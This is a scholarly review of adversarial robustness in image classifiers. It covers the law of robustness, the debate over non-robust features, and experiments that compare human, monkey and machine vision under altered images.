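Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned Christiano's claim about network size into a theorem. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. Moving the input by a distance of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1 if the constant is 1, but by as much as 5 if the constant is 50, which is more than enough to flip a label.

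Their result concerns a function with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples, each made of d numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the Lipschitz constant must be at least

√(nd / p)

By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about n parameters to fit n examples. With that many, its Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change as its input changes, is at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. This is large for images. Lowering the bound to about 1, which would allow a much smoother fit, takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

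The theorem rests on three main assumptions. First, the parameters must be bounded, and small changes to them must produce small changes in the function. Second, the labels must contain some noise that nobody could predict from the input, and the function must fit the training data so closely that it has memorised some of this noise. Third, the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that each satisfy it.

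Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of very many variables takes almost the same value on most inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L and each input x has d variables, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution of the inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. If d is 3,072 and both c and L are 1, the probability of a difference of 0.1 or more is below one in two million. If L is 10, the bound for the same difference exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

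The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. To fit the data, a smooth function chosen before anyone sees the labels must return +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest. But the function is almost constant, so one or both of these values must be rare, with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it matches all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). If we round each of a network's p parameters to a fixed precision, the number of functions it can represent is roughly exponential in p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound on L.

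CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, and one with 1.5 million parameters at least 10. The bound falls to 1 only at about 150 million parameters. For 300 million images of the same size, nd is about 9 × 10¹¹, so lowering the bound to 1 would take nearly a trillion parameters. A network of 150 million parameters that fitted those images below the noise level would have a constant of at least 78. Schmidt and colleagues show that robustness needs more data, but more data also raises the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires.

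These figures use the raw number of pixel values, but natural images vary in far fewer independent ways. In a discussion they called "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggested replacing d with a smaller "effective dimension". For MNIST, they took it to be between 15 and 150, which means a robust model would need 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. These results match the estimate only loosely, but better than they match the rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks that people had trained for robustness on it had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that the reason there were no robust ImageNet models might simply be that nobody had trained a large enough one.

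The ImageNet estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke took it to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, or around 2,000, but they also cited a study that put it at about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, a dimension of 40 would require only about 560 million parameters, a size robustly trained networks had already reached. They argued that data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, so the effective dimension is probably higher than 40, but nobody knows by how much.

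The formula also leaves out constants that matter. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which extends the result to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs, gives an explicit version that multiplies the square root by a factor of at most 1/512. For the CIFAR-10 network with 50,000 parameters, this reduces a bound of 55 to about 0.1, and the logarithms reduce it further. The theorem establishes how the required size grows with n and d, but it does not set a threshold for any particular dataset. The assumptions are less of a worry, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the law without the isoperimetry condition.

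The law's most important implication for the debate over scaling is that having enough parameters is necessary for a network to fit noisy data smoothly, but not sufficient. A large network can represent both smooth and jagged functions that fit the same data, and ordinary training does not require it to learn a smooth one. Adversarial training requires something close to smoothness, which is why Christiano's guess combines it with size.

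A function that fits the training data smoothly may still be useless on new data. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by constructing a function that stores every training example and places a small smooth bump over each. This function fits the data perfectly and changes slowly, so it is robust in the sense of the theorem. But random points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, so a new example almost always falls outside the bumps, where the function returns zero. Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between training error, smoothness and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem.

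Developers may also be able to avoid the size requirement by stopping training before the model fits the noise, because the law applies only to models that do. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped robustness. Training a small network to imitate a large one does little to avoid the requirement, because the same bound applies to the small network with at most a logarithmic improvement.

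### A dispute over scale alone

The law came up in a debate on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on an essay by Boaz Barak and Edelman about the risk of losing control of AI systems. The debate was apparently between Barak, a computer scientist, and Gwern Branwen, a writer who expects a great deal from scaling. Barak wrote that robustness against an adversary is much harder to achieve than ordinary performance and that the problem "does not simply go away on its own with scale", although more diverse training data helps against some attacks.

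Branwen answered that nobody knew this yet. He argued that the little research on how robustness changes with scale suggested that it improves. He added that the systems people cited as fragile were small, and guessed that KataGo, a Go program with known weaknesses, had only about ten million parameters. Defences against adversarial examples rarely lasted more than a year or two before someone broke them, which he took as a hint that small networks cannot be made robust. He also cited the law of robustness, which he summarised as the claim that much larger models would be sufficient for robustness and might be necessary. He had this backwards, since Bubeck and Sellke proved a form of necessity and left sufficiency open.

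Barak replied that parameter counts are not comparable between games, vision and language, and that the failure of defences on small models is no evidence that large ones would succeed. He then pointed to published comparisons of many image classifiers. In tests with natural shifts, such as photographs from a new source, models trained on more data did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, scored about 53% and 55% on the shifted images, against 60% and 63% on the usual ones. Under adversarial changes, the models trained on more data mostly did worse than their ordinary accuracy would predict, while adversarial training helped much more.

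Barak's comparison is good evidence that extra data alone does not bring adversarial robustness. It is weaker evidence about model size, because Barak assumed that more data and a bigger model have similar effects "to first approximation". In the law of robustness, however, more data raises the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, while more parameters reduce it. The comparison does not contradict Christiano's prediction, because he expected large models and large datasets to work together with adversarial training, and adversarial training helped most in Barak's comparison.

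## The view that models exploit real patterns that people ignore

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests why, in Barak's comparison, extra data helps a classifier with photographs from a new source but does so little against an attacker. Ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but people do not notice. A network trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with changes that people do not notice either. More photographs of the same kind would contain the same patterns, so the network would keep learning to use them.

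### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this theory, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and we scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that for some ρ above zero

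E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows, so that for some γ above zero

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5 for each of two features, and an attacker can lower the first average by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. The first feature still averages 0.4 under attack, so it is robust. The second averages −0.3 and now points towards the wrong label.

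Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences for two bell-shaped clusters of data. As a simple example, suppose each input consists of two numbers with independent noise. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number is the better predictor, because its class averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, while those of the first lie only one.

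The most accurate classifier therefore gives the second number forty times as much weight as the first, and it is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker who can move each input by a distance of 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that ignores the second number is right 84% of the time, and the same attack only reduces its accuracy to 79%.

In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, classifiers were vulnerable because they were trained on too few examples. Here the vulnerable classifier is the best possible one for unaltered inputs, so ordinary training with unlimited data would produce it.

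### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training photograph, they chose a wrong class, altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

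In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each picture, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave all pictures from one class the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
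| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network did far better, although to a person every label in its training set looked wrong.

The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule means that the faint patterns often outweighed the visible content and that they also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs. If the alterations had added only random quirks that the first network acquired by overfitting, the new network would have learned to associate those quirks with the new labels, but they would predict nothing about ordinary photographs. The new network should then have done no better than guessing. Under the fixed rule it should have done worse, because a network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary dogs as cats. Because different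 networks can learn the same patterns from the same kind of data, Ilyas and colleagues also offered these patterns as an explanation of transfer.

### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI pointed out that an attacker who cannot reverse a visible feature can still nudge it slightly towards the chosen class. In the version with random labels, visible features start with no correlation to the labels, so even a small nudge creates one that the new network can learn. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from visible features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said they had designed the fixed rule to prevent this. Under that rule, visible features are strongly associated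 with the wrong class and a nudge cannot change that, so the lower figure of 43.7% is the better evidence.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one, since the labels record how the old network classified each altered picture. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had hypothesized that the new network copies the old one's features. If the old network's answers had depended on useless quirks, a copy would have been useless on ordinary photographs.

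The most informative objection is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He looked for altered pictures that would fool one network while ten others of the same design still classified them correctly. These pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but they made a newly trained network return the attacker's chosen label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack of the same size.

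Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with his own pictures, using the fixed rule. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the label the rule assigned to their class, so it had learned from the visible content and learned nothing useful from the alterations. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, meaning that they depend on one network's peculiarities and contain no useful pattern.

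Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They had claimed that "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". They also saw support for their theory in the fact that the examples with no useful pattern did not transfer. But they added that networks trained under the fixed rule relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible content. Nakkiran's results support this only in part. When he used a standard attack with a budget of 8/255, the new network gave 23.7% of ordinary photographs their correct label and 40.4% the label that the rule assigned, so visible content had more influence. When he limited the total change to the picture instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the faint patterns had more influence. The network learned useful faint patterns in both cases, but their influence depended on the attack.

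Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argued, no such patterns exist. It contains squares that are nearly black (pixel values close to −1) or nearly white (close to +1), and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell the squares apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. When he trained a large network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here the vulnerability comes from memorised noise, as in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, and better training removes it.

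Another dispute concerns the definition of non-robust features, which Nakkiran called vacuous because every dataset has such features under it. Anyone can create one by taking a robust feature and adding a term that is negligible on natural images but can be made large by an attacker. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a mixture of this kind. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their formulas allow such mixtures, but argued that these cannot explain their results. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than one would expect from such a broad definition.

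### Tests with other training methods

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the faint patterns also help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks in three such ways on pictures built to contain only the non-robust features of a supervised network. One method trains the network to recognise two modified copies of a picture as the same picture, another trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached on natural pictures.

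On CIFAR-10, pictures with only robust features gave at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every training method, while pictures with only non-robust features gave as little as 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and not "real" features.

That conclusion goes further than the results support. A pattern can predict the label even if some training methods don't pick it up. A network that learns by filling in missing patches may gain little from a faint pattern, because the pattern hardly affects how the patch looks. The results do show that the training objective helps determine which patterns a network uses. But the networks that Li and colleagues trained without labels were still easy to attack, so the results don't show that such training makes a network robust.

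Later work has cast more doubt on a second experiment in the 2019 paper. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a set of pictures containing mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues repeated this with AutoAttack and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was only about 12%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 2% at 8/255, far below the 61.6% from adversarial training. They attribute the difference to non-robust features left in the supposedly robust pictures.

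The relabelling experiment itself has held up better. Crawford and colleagues replicated it and then tried to measure how many adversarial examples are bugs. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered picture also changed the combined answer of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If it did not, they counted the example as a bug. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the examples when only very small changes to the picture were allowed. When larger changes were allowed, most examples used features of the data.

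This method assumes that examples which exploit real patterns transfer, so it can't also prove that they do. A separate check gives the distinction some support. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures altered by a standard attack, 95% kept the wrong label. Among pictures chosen not to transfer, only 4% kept it, and 86% went back to the correct one. The two kinds may also need different remedies. A training method that avoids parameter settings where small shifts sharply raise the loss made bugs less of a problem. Adversarially trained networks also resisted bugs, but on CIFAR-10 they failed once the allowed change to the image reached about 32/255, which was large enough to change the predictive features themselves.

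### Buckner's theory of artefacts

A pattern that predicts labels on new photographs isn't random noise, but in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that it might not be a real property of the things in the photographs either. He proposes a third category, the artefact, which arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but the flare isn't in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens. People who know how flares arise can learn from them without being misled. When Buckner revised the argument for a journal, he added the Doppler effect, which makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch. Someone who doesn't understand the effect will draw a false conclusion about the horn, but weather forecasters use the effect to measure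 the speed of an approaching storm.

A pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. Many animals, including birds, have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so a bird may see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might not understand the bird's mating display.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that worked for their ancestors. Buckner points out that this justification is practical, so other senses of similarity could work as well or better, especially on problems our ancestors never faced.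 His main example is protein folding, where AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that AlphaFold may rely on patterns spread along the whole protein chain that people cannot grasp.

He suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers could classify non-robust features by type and find out which design choices produce each type. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They could also intervene, because changing a real cause should change its effects. By contrast, if flickering light in a forest sets off a migraine aura, treating the aura does not change the forest.

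Medical images are a hard case for this theory because a diagnosis might depend on a useful but unexplained pattern. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels on five sets of small medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on non-robust features was 59% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. A network free to use all features reached 89%, and an adversarially trained one only 76%. A hospital that avoided non-robust features would therefore misread more slides, at least as long as new slides resembled those in the study.

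When Mouton and colleagues degraded the test pictures with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the ranking of the two networks reversed. On tissue slides, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 25%, while the adversarially trained network's was 46%. The ranking also reversed on three of the other four datasets.

We can't tell from the blurring test whether the faint patterns are artefacts, because blurring would destroy a fine pattern whether it came from diseased tissue or from the microscope. Testing slides from other hospitals would be more informative, because a pattern that came from one hospital's equipment should stop being predictive elsewhere. Mouton and colleagues say that such a test is still needed. Buckner's theory explains why relying on the pattern need not be a mistake and what we would have to know before trusting it, but we can't yet use it to determine whether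 this pattern comes from the tissue or the equipment.

Knowing a pattern's origin would not make it safe from tampering either. A forecaster can rely on the Doppler effect because nobody is manipulating the radar signal. On the medical images, a strong attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero, while adversarially trained ones kept 57% to 74%. Patterns can also mislead models without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features.

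### What follows for scaling

If faint patterns help predict the labels, adding more data of the same kind will not teach a network to ignore them. Ordinary training would not teach a larger network to ignore them either, and the larger network may even find more. Scale could still reduce failures caused by bugs such as overfitting, which more data makes less likely. On this view, though, ordinary training would leave a network vulnerable even if all the bugs were gone.

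Changing the training objective could help where more data does not. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves this for adversarial training on a simplified type of data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense. On such data, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the others. On the medical datasets, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points. Another drawback, according to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), is that the altered pictures used in adversarial training contain non-robust features of the wrong class. The paper argues that a network which classifies these pictures correctly must have memorised those features.

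Ilyas and colleagues concluded that developers will have to build "human priors" into training to make models robust, meaning assumptions about which differences between images should count. This supports part of the limits argument, because it implies that scaling ordinary training will not remove the failures. But it attributes the failures to the training objective. The same network can become much more robust when that objective changes, so its vulnerability under ordinary training is not evidence of a limit on what learning machines can do.

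Chollet or Marcus could answer that the altered panda is still a panda, no matter how useful the reversed pattern is on other photographs. A person can see this without a list of permitted changes, whereas adversarial training requires somebody to choose a perturbation budget. The relabelling experiment does not show whether a more general objective could replace that choice, because it tests only which patterns a network can learn from labels.

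## The view that the comparison with people is mistaken

The limits argument relies on people as an example of general intelligence without adversarial failures. A person still sees a panda in an altered image that a network labels a gibbon, so whatever makes people generally intelligent seems like it should also prevent such errors. Some critics reply that people are less robust than this assumes, and that nobody has attacked human vision as thoroughly as researchers attack networks. Others accept that people and networks make different errors but deny that this shows which is more capable.

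### How far altered images can mislead people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so experiments on people depend on transfer. Researchers use a network to find a change, then show the altered picture to a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs so that ten networks would all mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Their budget of 32/255 produces visible changes. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels.

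Any visible disturbance might make a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment included control pictures with the same change added upside down, which almost never fooled the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the controls. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the change had pushed them towards a particular class as well as making the picture harder to recognise. With unlimited time, however, people generally saw what the pictures showed.

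Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), so the data are probably the same. They estimate that the changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down controls. They then ran new experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other, and chose which looked more like a cat. In other rounds they chose which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the cleaner picture could not explain the results.

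With a change of 2/255, people picked the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures picked it 85.3% of the time. We would see these rates if the change decided 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's, and the rest were coin flips. The human bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Even at 16/255, people made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture, whereas changes of 2/255 per pixel halved an ImageNet network's accuracy in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

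Ordinary networks may be poor guides to what would fool a person. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks instead and found much larger effects. They limited the total change to each picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 150,528 colour values (each on a scale from 0 to 1). Their main limit was 30, equal to about 20/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, and random changes of up to about 30 have little effect on people's judgments.

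Gaziv and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. When the pictures had been changed using a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same total size made using an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief viewing time does not explain the result.

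The change of 20/255 per value is only slightly larger than the 16/255 change that caused relatively few errors in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. People therefore resist the particular changes that fool ordinary networks, but not every change of similar size.

It is less clear that these people were making mistakes. If an attacker turns a dog into a recognisable bird, "bird" may be the right answer. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that total changes above about 19 may alter what a picture shows. With a budget above 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object, without using a network. Gaziv and colleagues tried blending in a photograph of the target animal within their budget, and this had no effect.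 Their test does not settle the objection, because blending spreads the change over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates it in one place.

The same doubt applies to tests of machines, since some attacked images in standard benchmarks no longer fit their labels. The results at a budget of 30 therefore don't clearly show that people err, but they do show that pictures people put in quite different categories can have similar pixel values. A system that agrees with people can't also keep the original label for every change of that size.

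### Neurons that are easier to fool than the animal

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition, and fitted a network to the responses. They then used the network to find small changes that should alter the response at each site, showed the monkey the altered pictures, and refitted the network to the results. They repeated this over six days.

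Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest change in response they could cause, divided by how much the response normally varies between pictures. For changes to the picture of the same size, the biological sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the corresponding layer of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks.

The changes were also smaller than in the experiments on people. Total budgets ranged from 1 to 10, or from under 1/255 to about 7/255 per value if spread evenly. At a budget of 1, people who saw the original and altered pictures in quick succession could tell them apart 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, a change of about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At 10, the sites fired at about 310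 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite natural category, although the altered pictures usually did not look as if they belonged to that category.

These results concern individual recording sites, not what the monkey saw. An attack can change both a unit in an ordinary network and the network's final answer, but a brain might correct errors by combining many neurons or through later processing. Guo and colleagues gave this as one possible explanation for why primate vision seems robust even though its neurons are sensitive. Their other explanation was that primate vision is not robust, and nobody has yet looked for its failures with a strong enough attack.

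### What an equal test would require

Elsayed and colleagues had left the same question open. People with unlimited time may resist their pictures because the brain's feedback and sideways connections, which the tested networks lacked, make it more robust. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but changes found on networks without such connections may not transfer to the brain. In a case study on visual reasoning in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary for tasks that earlier work had suggested require it. This is a reason not to assume the first explanation just because brains have these connections.

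Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, so testing a network only with attacks built on other networks would overestimate its robustness. Every test on people has this limitation, so the measured robustness of human vision is an upper estimate. A better attack can have a much larger effect, as in the monkey experiment, where the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7 times between the second and the sixth day as Guo and colleagues refined their model of the recording sites.

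This uncertainty weakens the limits argument, which depends on people being robust, because stronger attacks could only lower the estimate of how robust they are. It does not show that people are as fragile as ordinary networks. Nobody has found a change of 2/255 that makes an unhurried person mistake a panda for a gibbon, and our inability to run a stronger attack on people is not evidence that it would succeed.

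In Veerabadran and colleagues' test, people and the network both faced a transferred attack, and people did far better (52% against 85.3%). This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the changes came from networks that resemble the tested network more than they resemble a brain. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with an adversarially trained network that had not produced the changes, and found that it took about twice as large a change to disrupt people at the same rate. The true gap may be smaller, since the changes again came from networks of the same design as the one tested.

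In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines or animals against an inflated idea of human ability, and argues that it threatens the validity of comparisons between people and deep networks. The premise that a generally intelligent system would never be fooled by adversarial examples looks like an instance of this. A more modest premise is that such a system would not be fooled by changes as small as those that fool ordinary networks. The human evidence is consistent with that premise but can't establish it. People are a single case in which general intelligence and considerable robustness occur together, which doesn't show whether general intelligence requires that robustness.

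### Performance and competence

Even if people are far more robust than networks, the difference might not come from how each understands objects. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when it has to use that knowledge (performance). An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" has not forgotten how to conjugate "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know things fall and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

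The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because the difference remained even when he didn't have to speak, it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

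Firestone recommends similar care in comparing people with machines. Researchers can give machines human-like limits, give people machine-like limits, or fit the task to each. More recently, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the same problem in tests of newer AI systems, where incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people may miss changes like the one in the panda example because of limited eyesight, not because of the concepts they use to classify objects. A screen may not even display the change. In either case, a person who says "panda" has not judged the tampering irrelevant, because it never reached the part of the brain that recognises pandas. The correct answer is therefore little evidence that the person understands pandas better than the model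 does.

The limits of the eye do not explain every case, however. At 32/255 people could see the changes, and with enough time they still gave the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues also put an artificial retina in front of their networks to blur the pictures roughly as the eye does. The networks used to build the attack still got every altered picture wrong, so the blur did not make them resist it as people do.

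Unlike people, networks are also limited to a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone note that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but a classifier has no way to express that difference. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people would agree with networks more often if people had to choose labels too. In most of their eight experiments, people had to guess which label a machine had given to a strange image.

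The first experiment used 48 synthetic patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Each of the 200 participants chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob, participants did better than chance on 71% of the images. When asked what each image was, with all 48 labels to choose from, they did better than chance on 81% of the images.

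Zhou and Firestone found similar agreement for patterns like television static, altered digits, photographs with a disturbance in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures. For the altered digits, people had to pick a digit other than the original. The results suggest that people can detect some of the features networks respond to. But people who can guess a machine's answer would not necessarily give that answer themselves, and many of the images were artificial patterns with no correct label. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from.

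Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute even the limited claim. They found agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Someone who sees an orange-yellow blob and must choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can pick "bagel" without seeing anything like a bagel. In five further experiments, they varied the images, the available labels, the method of attack and the network's training data. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

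Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack is visible, transfers well and fools a highly accurate system, people will tend to judge that its images resemble the target class. Dujmović and colleagues selected images that several networks confidently gave the same label, and people still seldom agreed with that label. Networks can therefore share a response that people do not. This supports the limits argument's claim that the networks have something in common, but not its claim about what that is.

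A network has to give some answer to a meaningless pattern because its list of labels is fixed, but that doesn't explain why it labels a panda "gibbon" when "panda" is also on the list. The panda error therefore probably reflects a real difference between what ordinary networks and people have learned. Firestone treats whether machines resemble people as a separate question from whether they are intelligent, so even a confirmed difference would not show that the network is less capable overall.

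### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect a capable machine to make different errors from people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they reject the idea of a single scale on which machines go from below human intelligence to above it.

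Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it works or behaves like ours and "strange" if it does not. AI systems are strange in this sense because they have a different structure and history and already combine abilities beyond ours with surprising failures. They compare this to flight, which evolved independently in several lineages. Different kinds of wing achieve similar results but fail in different conditions. An image classifier may likewise recognise most objects as well as a person does, but use a different method and fail on pictures that a person finds easy.

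On this view, critics such as Marcus read too much into adversarial examples. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They take it to show that a network deceived by an altered image is responding reasonably to features that people cannot see. They are equally cautious about machines' successes. They argue that a high IQ test score may indicate broad abilities in a person but does not show that a machine has them.

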